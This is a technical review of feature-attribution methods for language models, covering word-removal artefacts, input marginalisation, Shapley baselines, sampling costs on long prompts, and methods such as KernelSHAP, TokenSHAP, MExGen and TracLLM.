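A model can sometimes guess the likely question from the paragraph alone, so a correct answer to the one-word question "did" is not absurd, but the model's confidence is harder to justify. One paragraph names the places where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised before the Super Bowl. Without the word "Broncos", the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" fits both places. A reader should then be about 50% sure of either, but the model's confidence stayed at about 90%.

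Leave-one-out would give "Broncos" a score near zero here. Feng and colleagues consider that score correct because the model ignores the word, and they blame the model. Attribution has a more serious problem after several words are removed. In another question, removing a single other word moved "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. A Shapley value averages over many inputs with words removed in this way.

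Input reduction searches for texts that preserve the prediction, so it shows that such texts exist, but not how common they are among random coalitions. The results also vary between models and tasks. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) applied input reduction to BERT models that classify the sentiment towards a named target, and most of the reduced texts it discusses still made sense. The procedure never removed the words that named the target, which may have helped the texts stay meaningful.

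Feng and colleagues lessened the problem by fine-tuning the models to be uncertain on texts with words removed. The average length at which removal stopped rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words on SQuAD, but only from 1.5 to 2.2 on SNLI. Accuracy on full texts stayed almost the same.

### What the scores reflect

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that, for a single trained model, we can tell why confidence fell even when the input is out-of-distribution. The analyst replaced some words and the output changed, so the replacement clearly caused the change. Different training might have produced a model that reacted differently, but that would be a different model from the one being explained.

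Hase and colleagues object that scores computed by removing words are socially misaligned, meaning that they convey something other than what people expect. People expect a score to reflect what the model learned from data about a word's value as evidence. But when an input is unlike anything in training, the output depends heavily on the model's prior, meaning the tendencies built in by its design and training settings, and on the random numbers that set its initial weights.

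Suppose a developer fine-tunes BERT to rate the sentiment of single words, and an analyst scores each word by replacing it with a mask token. Each score is then the model's output for the word minus its output for a mask token alone. The fine-tuning data never included that token, so the data didn't determine what the model should output for it. Fine-tuning again on the same data with a different random seed could therefore produce a different score for the same word.

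These scores may satisfy an engineer who wants to know how one particular model behaves on text with words removed. But someone who wants to know whether a model learned to associate a name with creditworthiness would not want the answer to depend on a random seed.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words. They fine-tuned ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and on SST2, removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens, and measured accuracy. Each method removed the same tokens, so the researchers took a larger drop in accuracy as a sign that the altered texts were further out of distribution.

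Attention masking and the mask token did best. The better of the two beat the third-best method by a maximum that ranged from 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. On SST2 with BERT, the zero vector was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token. Averaging over substitutes chosen by a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

In that last result, accuracy may have fallen because the substituted texts supported different labels, not because they were unfamiliar. If a film review loses 80% of its words and a language model fills the gaps, the new text can be fluent and express the opposite opinion. The comparison between deletion, special tokens and attention masking is more convincing because none of them adds new words.

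Hase and colleagues recommend attention masking or the mask token for models with ordinary training. Most decoder-only models have no mask token, which leaves attention masking, and results from BERT may not carry over to them. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence from Llama 3.1-8B in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*. They used 350 questions about short passages to test AtMan, a method that alters attention to a token and records how the output changes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, AtMan scored 0.32 for ranking the tokens of the correct answer highly, compared with 0.11 for random scores and 0.57 for AttnLRP, a method that passes scores backwards through the network. The test can't show whether unfamiliar inputs kept AtMan well below the best score.

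### Training on reduced texts

Hase and colleagues' main remedy, Counterfactual Training, is to include reduced texts in the model's training data. Each text in a training batch appears twice, once in full and once with only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, with the same label both times.

On SNLI, this raised BERT's accuracy on reduced texts by up to 22.9 points and eliminated nearly all the differences between the removal methods. Accuracy on full texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

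The training also changed how much removing words seemed to matter. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, Hase and colleagues used random search to look for the words whose removal most lowered the model's confidence. Removing the words they found lowered confidence by an average of 55.8 points in ordinary models, but by only 31.6 in models with Counterfactual Training. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to push an ordinary model's confidence to an extreme. The two sets of models may also rely on different words, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much of the larger drop was an artefact of unfamiliar inputs.

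*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) uses a similar procedure, masked fine-tuning, and tests it on texts in which every token is a mask. Such a text contains no evidence, so the best a classifier can do is always choose the most common class. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that, which means the mask tokens shifted some of their predictions to other classes. Models with masked fine-tuning reached the expected level. Masked fine-tuning did not reduce accuracy on full texts, but it took about twice as many passes through the data and was unstable on two of the tasks.

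Counterfactual Training conflicts with the remedy of Feng and colleagues, who trained models to be as uncertain as possible on reduced texts. Counterfactual Training keeps the original label for those texts. If 70% of the reviews that contain "slow" are negative, a model trained this way should learn to give "slow" on its own a 70% probability of being negative. Feng and colleagues' objective pushes that probability towards 50% if "slow" is the word left after reduction. The training target therefore determines how much credit a word can receive when it appears alone.

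With both remedies, as with Steerling-8B, the scores explain a new model, which may have learned to use different words from the original.

### Averaging over plausible substitutes

Kim and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and alter the texts that it reads. Their method, input marginalisation, replaces the word at position $i$ with each word $w$ that could plausibly stand there and averages the outputs:

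$$\bar f_i = \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f(x_{i \to w})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text with position $i$ blank, and $x_{i \to w}$ is the text with $w$ in that position. The probabilities $p$ come from BERT, which predicts the word at a mask token placed in the gap. The score is the difference in log-odds, $\log_2 \frac{P}{1-P}$, between the original prediction and the average. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries and each candidate requires a run of the classifier, so the method ignores candidates with a probability below 0.00001 and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

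In tests on sentiment classifiers, words that people had labelled neutral received an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when a padding token replaced them. This suggests that padding exaggerated the importance of words such as "to".

Harbecke and Alt independently proposed nearly the same method but subtract probabilities instead of log-odds. They argue that analysts should examine text models only on inputs that could occur. Using RoBERTa classifiers and substitutes from BERT, they measured the correlation between their scores and those from deletion. The average was 0.60 on MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), 0.52 on sentiment and 0.25 on CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). The correlation is lowest on CoLA, where deletion alone is most likely to change the answer. But a low correlation only shows that the methods differ, and Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that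 no general test shows which is better.

One of their examples shows how much the substitutes matter. RoBERTa rated "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. Their method gave "forced" a high score, but deletion did not, because "condescending" still made the phrase negative. BERT's substitutes for "forced" included "beautiful" and "wonderful", and either one made RoBERTa almost certain that the phrase was positive. The high score therefore reflects the difference between "forced" and words of praise rather than the effect of removing "forced".

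### Computing the average with a decoder-only model

A decoder-only model doesn't directly give the probability of a missing word given the text on both sides. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* obtains it with Bayes' rule. In its score, a prompt "without" a token is not a shorter prompt. The token's position stays, and the method averages over every entry in the vocabulary that could fill it. The weight of candidate $w$ is

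$$B(w) = \frac{P(w \mid \text{before})\; P(\text{after} \mid \text{before}, w)}{\sum_{w'} P(w' \mid \text{before})\; P(\text{after} \mid \text{before}, w')}$$

where "before" and "after" are the parts of the prompt on either side of the gap. Every factor is a product of next-token probabilities, which the model supplies.

Suppose the gap comes just before "good" and has only two candidates. The model gives "not" a probability of 0.1 and "very" 0.3, and then gives "good" a probability of 0.05 after "not" and 0.2 after "very". The products are 0.005 and 0.06, so the weights are about 0.08 and 0.92. The weighted average then serves as the denominator of the score:

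$$A = \log \frac{P(r \mid \text{prompt})}{\sum_w B(w)\, P(r \mid \text{prompt with } w)}$$

where $r$ is the model's response.

This version takes its substitutes from the model under examination, not a second language model, so they are probable under that model but not always plausible to a person. In one prompt, the chat version of LLaMA-3.2 1B split the label "Passage" into "Pass" and "age", and one of its top substitutes for "age" was "entence", which makes "Passentence". The token "age" received a negative score because the response was more probable on average with substitutes in its place. When the researchers changed the label to "Passentence", the model's garbled response became coherent, as it also did when they used "Sentence".

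The method takes a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 50-token prompt requires 5 million altered prompts. The paper suggests keeping only the most probable substitutes, but leaves this for future work. Its experiments cover seven short prompts and eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters each. In most cases the scores did better than or about as well as those from five other methods, which is encouraging, but the test was very small.

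### Predictable words score near zero

All three versions share a weakness that follows from the formula. The original word is one of its own substitutes. If its probability given the context is $q$, the difference between the original output and the average is

$$f(x) - \bar f_i = (1 - q)\,\big(f(x) - \bar f_{\text{other}}\big)$$

where $\bar f_{\text{other}}$ is the average output over all the other candidates. As $q$ approaches 1, the difference approaches zero, however much the model depends on the word.

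In the phrase "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a probability $q$ of 0.9997. If $f$ is a probability and the score is a difference in probabilities, the score for "hot" can't exceed 0.0003. Kim and colleagues use log-odds, which can enlarge such differences when a prediction is close to 0 or 1, but the score still approaches zero as $q$ approaches 1. Pham and colleagues confirmed the effect by randomising the classifier's weights three times. The scores of the predictable words stayed near zero each time.

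For the decoder-only version, the same reasoning gives an upper limit. The sum in the denominator includes the actual token's own term, so it is at least $q\,P(r \mid \text{prompt})$, and $A \le \log(1/q)$. At $q = 0.98$ the score can't exceed about 0.02, so a token this predictable can't count strongly for a response, but it can still count strongly against one because there is no matching lower limit. If the substitutes that make up the remaining 2% of the probability made the response 100 times as probable, the score would be about −1.1.

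*Probabilistic Attribution* treats near-zero scores for predictable tokens as the expected result. This is reasonable if the scores are meant to measure how much information a word adds to the rest of the text, since a reader who can guess "hot" learns little from seeing it. But the scores are misleading as a measure of which words the model uses, because a model may rely entirely on "hot" even when it could have predicted the word from the context.

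Pham and colleagues also found that input marginalisation was no better than plain deletion in leave-one-out on any of four measures. They used these measures because Kim and colleagues' main test replaced words using BERT, as their input marginalisation method does, and the ranking reversed when the test deleted words instead. One reason marginalisation was no better is that deleting a single word hardly affects a classifier's accuracy, which leaves little for marginalisation to improve.

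The result was different for LIME, which removes many words at once. Filling the gaps with BERT's top suggestions consistently improved LIME in tests that retrained the classifier, but not in comparisons with the words people marked as important. This fits the idea that unfamiliar text does more harm as more words are removed, and Shapley estimates also involve removing many words at once.

### True to the model or true to the data

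For Shapley values, the choice between a fixed replacement and plausible substitutes is a choice of value function. With a fixed baseline $b$, the value of a coalition is the output when the missing parts take their baseline values. With a conditional fill, it is the average output over texts that contain the parts in the coalition:

$$v_{\text{fixed}}(S) = f(x_S, b_{N \setminus S}), \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

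Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a text contains "Kong" and 0 otherwise, and ignores the word "Hong". Half of the texts in its data contain "Hong Kong" and the other half contain neither word.

| Words kept | Value with a fixed blank | Value with a conditional fill |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | ½ |
| "Hong" | 0 | 1 |
| "Kong" | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of "Hong"** | 0 | ¼ |
| **Shapley value of "Kong"** | 1 | ¼ |

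With a conditional fill, "Hong" alone has a value of 1 because every text that contains it also contains "Kong". "Hong" therefore receives as much credit as "Kong", although the classifier ignores it. The fixed blank correctly reflects the classifier's formula, but requires running the classifier on "Kong" without "Hong", an input that never occurs in the data.

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) objects to conditional fills because they can give credit to features that the model doesn't use. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye et al., 2020) defends them, warning that unrealistic inputs can produce incorrect explanations and hide a model's indirect dependence on a sensitive attribute. For example, if a lender's model uses only postcodes, and postcodes reveal ethnicity, a fixed baseline gives ethnicity a score of zero. *True to the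 Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) argues that the right choice depends on the application.

The example also shows that predictable words score near zero partly because only one word is removed at a time. Leave-one-out with a conditional fill gives zero to both "Hong" and "Kong", since each word implies the other. The Shapley value gives each of them ¼ because it also counts the case where both are missing, but it requires substitutes for many words at once. Kim and colleagues extend their formula to two words by summing over every pair of candidates, so 100 candidates for each word require 10,000 runs. For hundreds of missing words, an analyst could only sample combinations of substitutes, and Harbecke and Alt warn that the language model's errors could grow as more of the text is removed.

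Being true to the model is less clearly useful for a language model than for the classifier in the "Hong Kong" example, which follows a simple rule that holds for every input. Hase and colleagues argue that a real model's response to a few scattered tokens may depend on its random initialisation. An attribution that uses a fixed baseline can therefore describe that response accurately and still reveal little about what the model learned.

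Counterfactual Training rewards a model for predicting the label from whichever words remain, so a classifier trained this way would learn to output 1 for "Hong" next to a blank and ½ for two blanks. The fixed fill would then give the same values as the conditional value function. "Hong" would receive an attribution of ¼ because the classifier uses it when "Kong" is missing.

### A fixed baseline for financial text

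Chen and Guo (*Shapley in Context*, 2026) defend the fixed baseline for a field where users have firm expectations about certain words. They prove that Shapley values with a fixed baseline meet several of these expectations. For example, if replacing the baseline wording with "strong" never lowers a model's sentiment score in any context, "strong" can't get a negative attribution score. If "strong" always raises the sentiment score at least as much as "stable" would, it gets at least as high an attribution score in the same sentence.

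Instead of blanks, they write neutral wording for each phrase. One example classifies a company by industry with BART-Large-MNLI, a model that judges whether a statement follows from a text. The full text calls the company "a leading AI lending marketplace", and the baseline omits "AI" and "lending". The model's probabilities for the technology sector are:

| Text | Probability of technology |
|---|---|
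| a leading marketplace | 0.24 |
| a leading AI marketplace | 0.82 |
| a leading lending marketplace | 0.05 |
| a leading AI lending marketplace | 0.56 |

Adding "AI" raises the probability by 0.58 without "lending" and by 0.51 with it, so the Shapley value of "AI" is about 0.55. The value for "lending" is about −0.22. All four texts are ordinary English, so the method has the advantages of a fixed baseline with little risk of confusing the model.

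For long documents, Chen and Guo treat everything under one heading as a single part. They asked ChatGPT-5.2 to rate the risks in Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 annual report from 0 to 10. The report's risk section has six headings, so there are only 64 coalitions, or combinations of headings, and the text remains readable when everything under a heading is removed. The rating was 10.0, and Chen and Guo's method attributed 4.0 of it to credit risks and 2.8 to market and liquidity risks.

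Chen and Guo consider this reasonable because the bank collapsed in 2023 after interest rates rose and depositors withdrew their money. But the example is weak evidence that the scores are right, because the model's training data may have covered the collapse. The model also gave a rating of 10.0 to Wells Fargo, which didn't collapse.

Their theorems hold for any fixed baseline, including one that produces nonsense, so the analyst has to avoid unfamiliar inputs by choosing the parts and replacement wording carefully. An analyst can find neutral wording for two adjectives or leave out six sections of a report, but has no comparable option for each of 1,000 tokens in a prompt.

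## How many model runs does a Shapley estimate need on a long prompt?

An exact Shapley value requires the model's output for every coalition. A prompt with $n$ parts has $2^n$ coalitions, which is 1,024 for 10 parts, 1,048,576 for 20 and more than a billion for 30. If each token is a part, the number of coalitions for a 10,000-token prompt has 3,011 digits.

Every coalition appears in the formula for every part, so a program that doesn't store outputs repeats the same runs for each part. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) calculate that a prompt with $n$ parts needs $n \cdot 2^n$ runs without storage and $2^n$ with it. For 10 parts, that is 10,240 runs or 1,024. They ran the full calculation on GPT-4.1 mini, but only for prompts that list 4 to 10 symptoms and ask for a diagnosis, with each symptom as one part. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) note in *Sampling Permutations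 for Shapley Value Estimation* that exact computation is NP-hard in general, so researchers don't expect a fast method that works for every value function.

### Sampling orders

Instead of averaging over all orders of arrival, an analyst can estimate the Shapley value from a random sample of them. For each order, the program runs the model on the empty coalition and again after adding each part. This takes $n + 1$ runs and gives one marginal contribution, the change in output when a part arrives, for every part. With $T$ orders, the cost and the estimate are

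$$\text{runs} = T(n+1), \qquad \hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_i^{(t)}$$

where $\Delta_i^{(t)}$ is the contribution of part $i$ in order $t$. If these contributions have standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the standard error of the estimate is $\sigma_i/\sqrt{T}$.

In the "not good" example, the contributions of "good" in the two orders are +1 and −1, so their standard deviation is 1. The standard error is therefore 0.1 after 100 sampled orders and 0.01 after 10,000, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many runs.

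Analysts may use very few orders. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) used four to explain how language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters classify financial records. A loan record with 21 features took 440 calls (4 orders × 22 coalitions per order × 5 calls per coalition). With four orders, the standard error is still half of $\sigma_i$.

*Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019), which scores training examples instead of tokens, proves how many orders are always enough. If the value function has range $r$, then

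$$T \ge \frac{2 r^2 n}{\epsilon^2} \ln \frac{2n}{\delta}$$

orders keep the total error, measured as the length of the vector of all $n$ errors, below $\epsilon$ with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$. With $r = \epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives about 3,600 orders for 200 parts and 258,000 for 10,000. The bound covers the worst case, so a particular prompt may need far fewer.

### The cost for 10,000 tokens

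Sampling 100 orders for a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes 100 × 10,001 = 1,000,100 runs. If missing tokens are deleted, the inputs average 5,000 tokens, so the model processes about 5 billion tokens in total. At 10,000 tokens per second, this would take nearly six days. If a placeholder replaces each missing token instead, every input keeps its full length and the total doubles to about 10 billion tokens.

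| Method | Model runs | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley, 100 orders, 10,000 tokens | 1,000,100 | 5 billion |
| Shapley, 100 orders, 200 sentences of 50 tokens | 20,100 | 100 million |
| Leave-one-out, token by token | 10,001 | 100 million |
| IG, 50 steps | 50 forward and 50 backward | 500,000 in each direction |

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so IG takes about as much computation as running 1.5 million tokens through the model in forward passes. The token-level Shapley estimate takes more than 3,000 times as much.

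The computation an estimate needs depends on the length of each run's input as well as the total number of tokens, because the computation in a run has two components. One grows in proportion to the length $L$, since every token passes through the same layers. The other, attention, grows with $L^2$, since the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Coalition sizes in an order are evenly spread from empty to full, so the first component averages half its value for the full prompt and the second averages a third. In Llama 3 8B, attention on 10,000 tokens takes about a sixth as much computation as everything else, so the average run takes a little under half as much as a run on the full prompt. On much longer prompts, attention takes most of the computation. Doubling the length then multiplies the computation for the same number of orders by up to eight, because there are twice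 as many runs and each takes up to four times as much.

Software can reduce the total by storing each token's internal vectors and reusing them for another input that starts the same way. This works in a decoder-only model because a token's vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it. When the next token in an order joins the coalition, the stored vectors for all tokens before it in the text stay valid. This saves half the work on average, reducing 5 billion tokens to about 2.5 billion. KernelSHAP benefits much less because it draws each coalition separately, and two random halves of a prompt already differ by the second token on average.

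Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023), in *TextGenSHAP*, measured the running time on T5 models, which read the input with a separate encoder. With 100 orders and ten retrieved documents, token-level scores took 12 to 20 hours per question on one A100 graphics processor. They fit inputs of up to 20,000 tokens on one processor by using FlashAttention, which computes attention with memory that grows with $L$ instead of $L^2$. FlashAttention also makes attention faster, but the number of comparisons still grows with $L^2$.

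They also sped up the runs themselves. Many coalitions lead to the same answer, so their program keeps a tree of the answers generated so far and checks in a single decoder pass whether a new coalition produces one of them. Together with skipping tokens in unimportant passages, this cut the time to about an hour or less. In one T5 variant, the encoder processes each passage separately, so the program can encode every passage once and then vary which ones it passes to the decoder. This cut the time to score whole documents from several minutes to less than ten seconds. An ordinary decoder-only model doesn't allow this, because its vectors for a passage depend on the passages before it.

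### Small scores and large errors

Completeness means that the scores sum to a fixed difference in output, so the average score gets smaller as the prompt is divided into more units. If a prompt raises the log-probability of an answer by 20, the average score is 0.1 when the units are 200 sentences but 0.002 when they are 10,000 tokens. The sampling error may not shrink at the same rate.

Suppose a prompt states the same fact in $k$ places, and the output is 1 if at least one mention remains and 0 otherwise. In each order, the first mention to arrive contributes 1 and the others contribute nothing. Each mention therefore has a Shapley value of $1/k$, and the standard deviation of its contributions is

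$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)}$$

For large $k$, the standard deviation of a mention's credit in one order is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, so the score of $1/k$ falls faster than the noise as $k$ grows. The relative error (standard error divided by score) after $T$ orders is $\sqrt{(k-1)/T}$. After 100 orders, that is 17% for 4 mentions and 99% for 100. With 100 mentions, about 37 would never be added before the others and would get a score of zero, although all 100 have the same Shapley value. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take 9,900 orders, or 99 million runs on a 10,000-token prompt.

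Mitchell and colleagues describe more careful ways to choose orders, such as pairing each order with its reverse. For "not good", a single pair contains both possible orders and gives the exact answer. With the repeated fact, the contributions in an order and its reverse have a correlation of $-1/(k-1)$, so for 100 mentions pairing reduces the variance by only about 1%. Another method selects evenly spread orders, and under certain conditions its error falls as $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt{T}$. Mitchell and colleagues found clear improvements on tabular and image data but did not test language models. Every order still takes $n + 1$ runs.

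Naudot and colleagues reduce the number of runs by computing Shapley values only within a sliding window of adjacent parts, leaving everything outside the window in place. With a window of three tokens, a 10,000-token prompt takes about 80,000 runs. But at that window size, this method never removes more than three tokens at a time, so if the mentions of a fact are far apart, they all score zero, as with leave-one-out.

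When the output is a generated answer, random variation between answers adds noise that doesn't shrink with prompt length either.

### KernelSHAP scores change with the random seed

In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) measured how much sampling noise affects the ranking of tokens. They estimated Shapley values for two BERT classifiers, one that rates Yelp reviews as positive or negative and one trained on MNLI. For 500 texts from each dataset, they repeated the estimate with five random seeds and compared the rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means two runs ranked the tokens identically and 0 means the rankings were unrelated.

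| Method | Yelp: rank correlation | Yelp: shared top-5 tokens | Yelp: seconds per text | MNLI: rank correlation | MNLI: shared top-5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 coalitions | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.79 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33 | 0.52 | 3.19 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123 | 0.76 | 4.08 |
| 25 sampled orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 184 | 0.75 | 3.54 |

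With 200 coalitions, two runs on the same review shared only about one of their top five tokens. Yang and colleagues write that the scores become stable only above 2,000 coalitions. Even this claim is generous, because they accept a correlation above 0.40, and 2,000 coalitions gave 0.37 on Yelp.

The result for 25 coalitions follows from the regression. A text with 100 tokens has 100 unknown scores, so many different sets of scores fit 25 coalitions equally well. A prompt of 10,000 tokens needs about 10,000 coalitions for the regression to have a unique solution, and more for that solution to be stable. Yang and colleagues also found that rankings were less stable on longer texts, with a clear decline by 20 tokens.

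Small numerical differences between runs can hide unstable rankings. With 25 coalitions on Yelp, the mean squared difference between two runs rounded to 0.00, even though their rankings were almost unrelated.

### Training a model to predict the scores

To avoid running the model this many times for each new text, Yang and colleagues trained a second BERT model to predict each token's score. They computed reference scores for a set of texts using 25 sampled orders, then trained the second model to match them. This is called amortisation because the repeated runs happen once, in advance, and all later texts benefit from them.

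The trained estimator takes less than 0.05 seconds per text, compared with 3.5 seconds for KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions. On Yelp, its rank correlation with the reference scores was 0.61, while KernelSHAP reached 0.51 with 2,000 coalitions and 0.70 with 8,000. On MNLI, the estimator reached 0.42 and KernelSHAP with 2,000 coalitions reached 0.60.

Sampling three orders gave a correlation of 0.60 on Yelp, and sampling two gave 0.41 on MNLI, so the estimator is only about as accurate as two or three sampled orders. Its predictions can also be a starting point for sampling, and adding two orders to them raised the correlation to 0.64 on Yelp and 0.47 on MNLI.

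The estimator never runs the classifier on altered versions of the new text. It relies on patterns that many texts share, such as the importance of emotional words in reviews, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss rare tokens. Its scores are also not guaranteed to satisfy completeness.

Each model to be explained needs its own training set. Yang and colleagues got good results on Yelp with about 5,000 texts. At 184 seconds per text, that takes more than ten days on one processor. For prompts of 10,000 tokens, the same kind of reference scores would take about 1.25 billion runs. *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a doctoral thesis (Yang, 2026), repeats these results, still only for BERT-based models.

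*TokenShapley* (2025) avoids sampling by computing exact Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour model. This simpler model may use the text differently from the language model, so the values may not hold for the language model.

### TokenSHAP

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) applies sampling to chat models. The method deletes some of the prompt's tokens, generates a response to the rest and measures its similarity to the full prompt's response, based on the words they share. A token's score is the average similarity when the token is present minus the average when it is absent.

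The method always includes the $n$ prompts that each have one token removed, and adds a random sample of the other combinations. The analyst sets the total as a share of all $2^n - 1$ combinations. (The published algorithm takes the smaller of $n$ and this share, which would leave no room for random combinations, so "larger" was presumably intended.) For a fixed share, the number of responses grows exponentially with $n$. Ten percent is about 100,000 responses for 20 tokens and 100 million for 30. A share small enough to be practical on a long prompt leaves few random combinations, and with none the method ranks tokens exactly as leave-one-out does.

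A difference of plain averages gives every coalition equal weight, so even with every combination included, it produces what game theorists call Banzhaf values rather than Shapley values. If the output is 1 only when all three words of a text are present, each word has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a Banzhaf value of 1/4. The difference matters more on long prompts, because nearly all the coalitions that can be formed from 1,000 tokens contain between 450 and 550 of them, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to every coalition size. The choice may matter little for ranking, though. When Enouen and colleagues used both kinds of score to rank passages for questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the results were 88.5 and 88.6 on a recall measure with a maximum of 100.

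Always including the prompts with one token removed also inflates the scores. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, removing any one of them leaves the response unchanged (a similarity of 1), and 100 random combinations have a similarity of 0.3. A token that appears in half of the random combinations then averages 0.77 when present and 0.31 when absent. It gets a score of about 0.45 before normalisation, even if it never affects the response. The inflation is similar for every token, so it distorts the values more than the ranking.

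Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into instructions from the Alpaca dataset and checked whether these words scored lower than the original ones. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.019 when they asked Llama 3 to rate the words. Random scores should produce no gap on average, but they produced one of 0.017, so about half of TokenSHAP's gap may not come from the method.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt don't report the lengths of their prompts, but their accuracy test suggests that many were very short. It compares sampled scores with scores from every combination of tokens, which would take over a million responses for a 20-token prompt. They also remark that sampling 10% of the combinations often adds almost nothing to the prompts with one token removed, which is true only up to about six or seven tokens. In the accuracy test, random combinations clearly improved the scores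 only when the share reached 40%, or about 419,000 responses for 20 tokens. Because each extra token doubles the number of combinations, this kind of sampling becomes more practical when tokens are grouped into larger units, as Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) do in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*.

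## How can attribution over a long context be made affordable?

The simplest way to reduce the number of model runs is to score larger units. Scoring 200 sentences instead of 10,000 tokens, for example, cuts a Shapley estimate from about a million runs to about 20,000. Below, "source" means a passage, usually a sentence or paragraph, that receives a single score.

Even 20,000 runs are too many for routine use, and a score for a whole paragraph doesn't show which words in it mattered. Researchers have therefore looked for further ways to reduce the computation, each of which relies on an assumption about the prompt or the model that can be false.

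### Sentences first, words later

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes MExGen, a procedure that divides a text finely only where it seems important. It first splits the text into large units, such as sentences, and scores them. It then rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1 and selects the units whose scores are both above a threshold and among the top $k$. Finally, it splits the selected units into phrases or words, leaves the others whole, and scores all the resulting units.

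The scores can come from leave-one-out, which takes one run per unit, or from either of two methods that remove a few units at a time. C-LIME, a version of LIME, removes at most two or three units together and uses five or ten runs per unit. L-SHAP averages marginal contributions as the Shapley value does, but only over removals of nearby units.

Suppose an article has 40 sentences of 25 words each. Scoring all 1,000 words with C-LIME at ten runs per unit takes 10,000 runs. MExGen scores the sentences first, which takes 400 runs. If it then splits three sentences into words, the second pass scores 37 sentences and 75 words, which takes another 1,120 runs. The total is 1,520 runs, less than a sixth of 10,000. In an earlier version of the paper, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) split at most three sentences per article for summaries and one per paragraph for question answering.

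The main experiments used news articles and single paragraphs, so they did not test contexts of 10,000 tokens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring units, up to 20% of the tokens, and recording how much the output changed. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B, the only decoder-only model in this comparison, and higher values are better.

| Dataset | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
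|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM (summaries) | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (summaries) | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| SQuAD (questions) | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

PartitionSHAP, from a widely used software library, divides the text into spans of tokens and gives every token in a span the same score. It had at least as many runs as MExGen, so the experiment shows that MExGen gets better scores with a similar amount of computation, but it doesn't measure a speed-up. PartitionSHAP did better than MExGen on only one of the eight combinations of model and dataset, which was the 20-billion-parameter Flan-UL2 summarizing CNN/Daily Mail articles.

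On Llama-3-8B, leave-one-out scored at most 1.5 points lower than C-LIME, and it needs only a tenth as many runs if C-LIME uses ten per unit. On these datasets, most of the benefit seems to come from the choice of units.

MExGen assumes that a sentence containing important words will get a high score as a whole. This can fail when two sentences state the same fact and the summary repeats it. Removing either sentence alone may change nothing, so leave-one-out scores both near zero and the procedure splits other sentences instead. C-LIME can remove the two together, but seldom does. In the 40-sentence article, both would be missing from only one or two of the 400 runs even if every run removed three sentences. L-SHAP never removes them together if they are far apart.

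### Searching by halves

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) starts with much larger units and searches for the $K$ sources that contribute most to a response. It splits the context in half repeatedly until it has more than $K$ groups. It then scores each group, keeps the best $K$ and splits those in half, repeating these steps until each remaining group contains one source.

With 200 sources and $K = 5$, the search starts with 8 groups of 25. It keeps five and splits them into ten groups of 12 or 13, and reaches single sources after six rounds of scoring. If the scores are Shapley values, one sampled order takes 9 runs in the first round and at most 11 in each of the other five, for a total of at most 64. Scoring every source directly would take 201. With 10,000 sources, the search takes at most 130 runs instead of 10,001, because doubling the number of sources adds only one round.

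The saving in tokens is greater because the groups that the search drops are also removed from the prompt, so each round processes a shorter text than the one before. With 200 sources of equal length, the search processes about a ninth as many tokens per order as the direct calculation.

Wang and colleagues also score each group by averaging only its largest marginal contributions, for example the top 20%. They argue that a plain average dilutes the score of a passage that completes a chain of reasoning, because the passage contributes only when the rest of the chain is already present.

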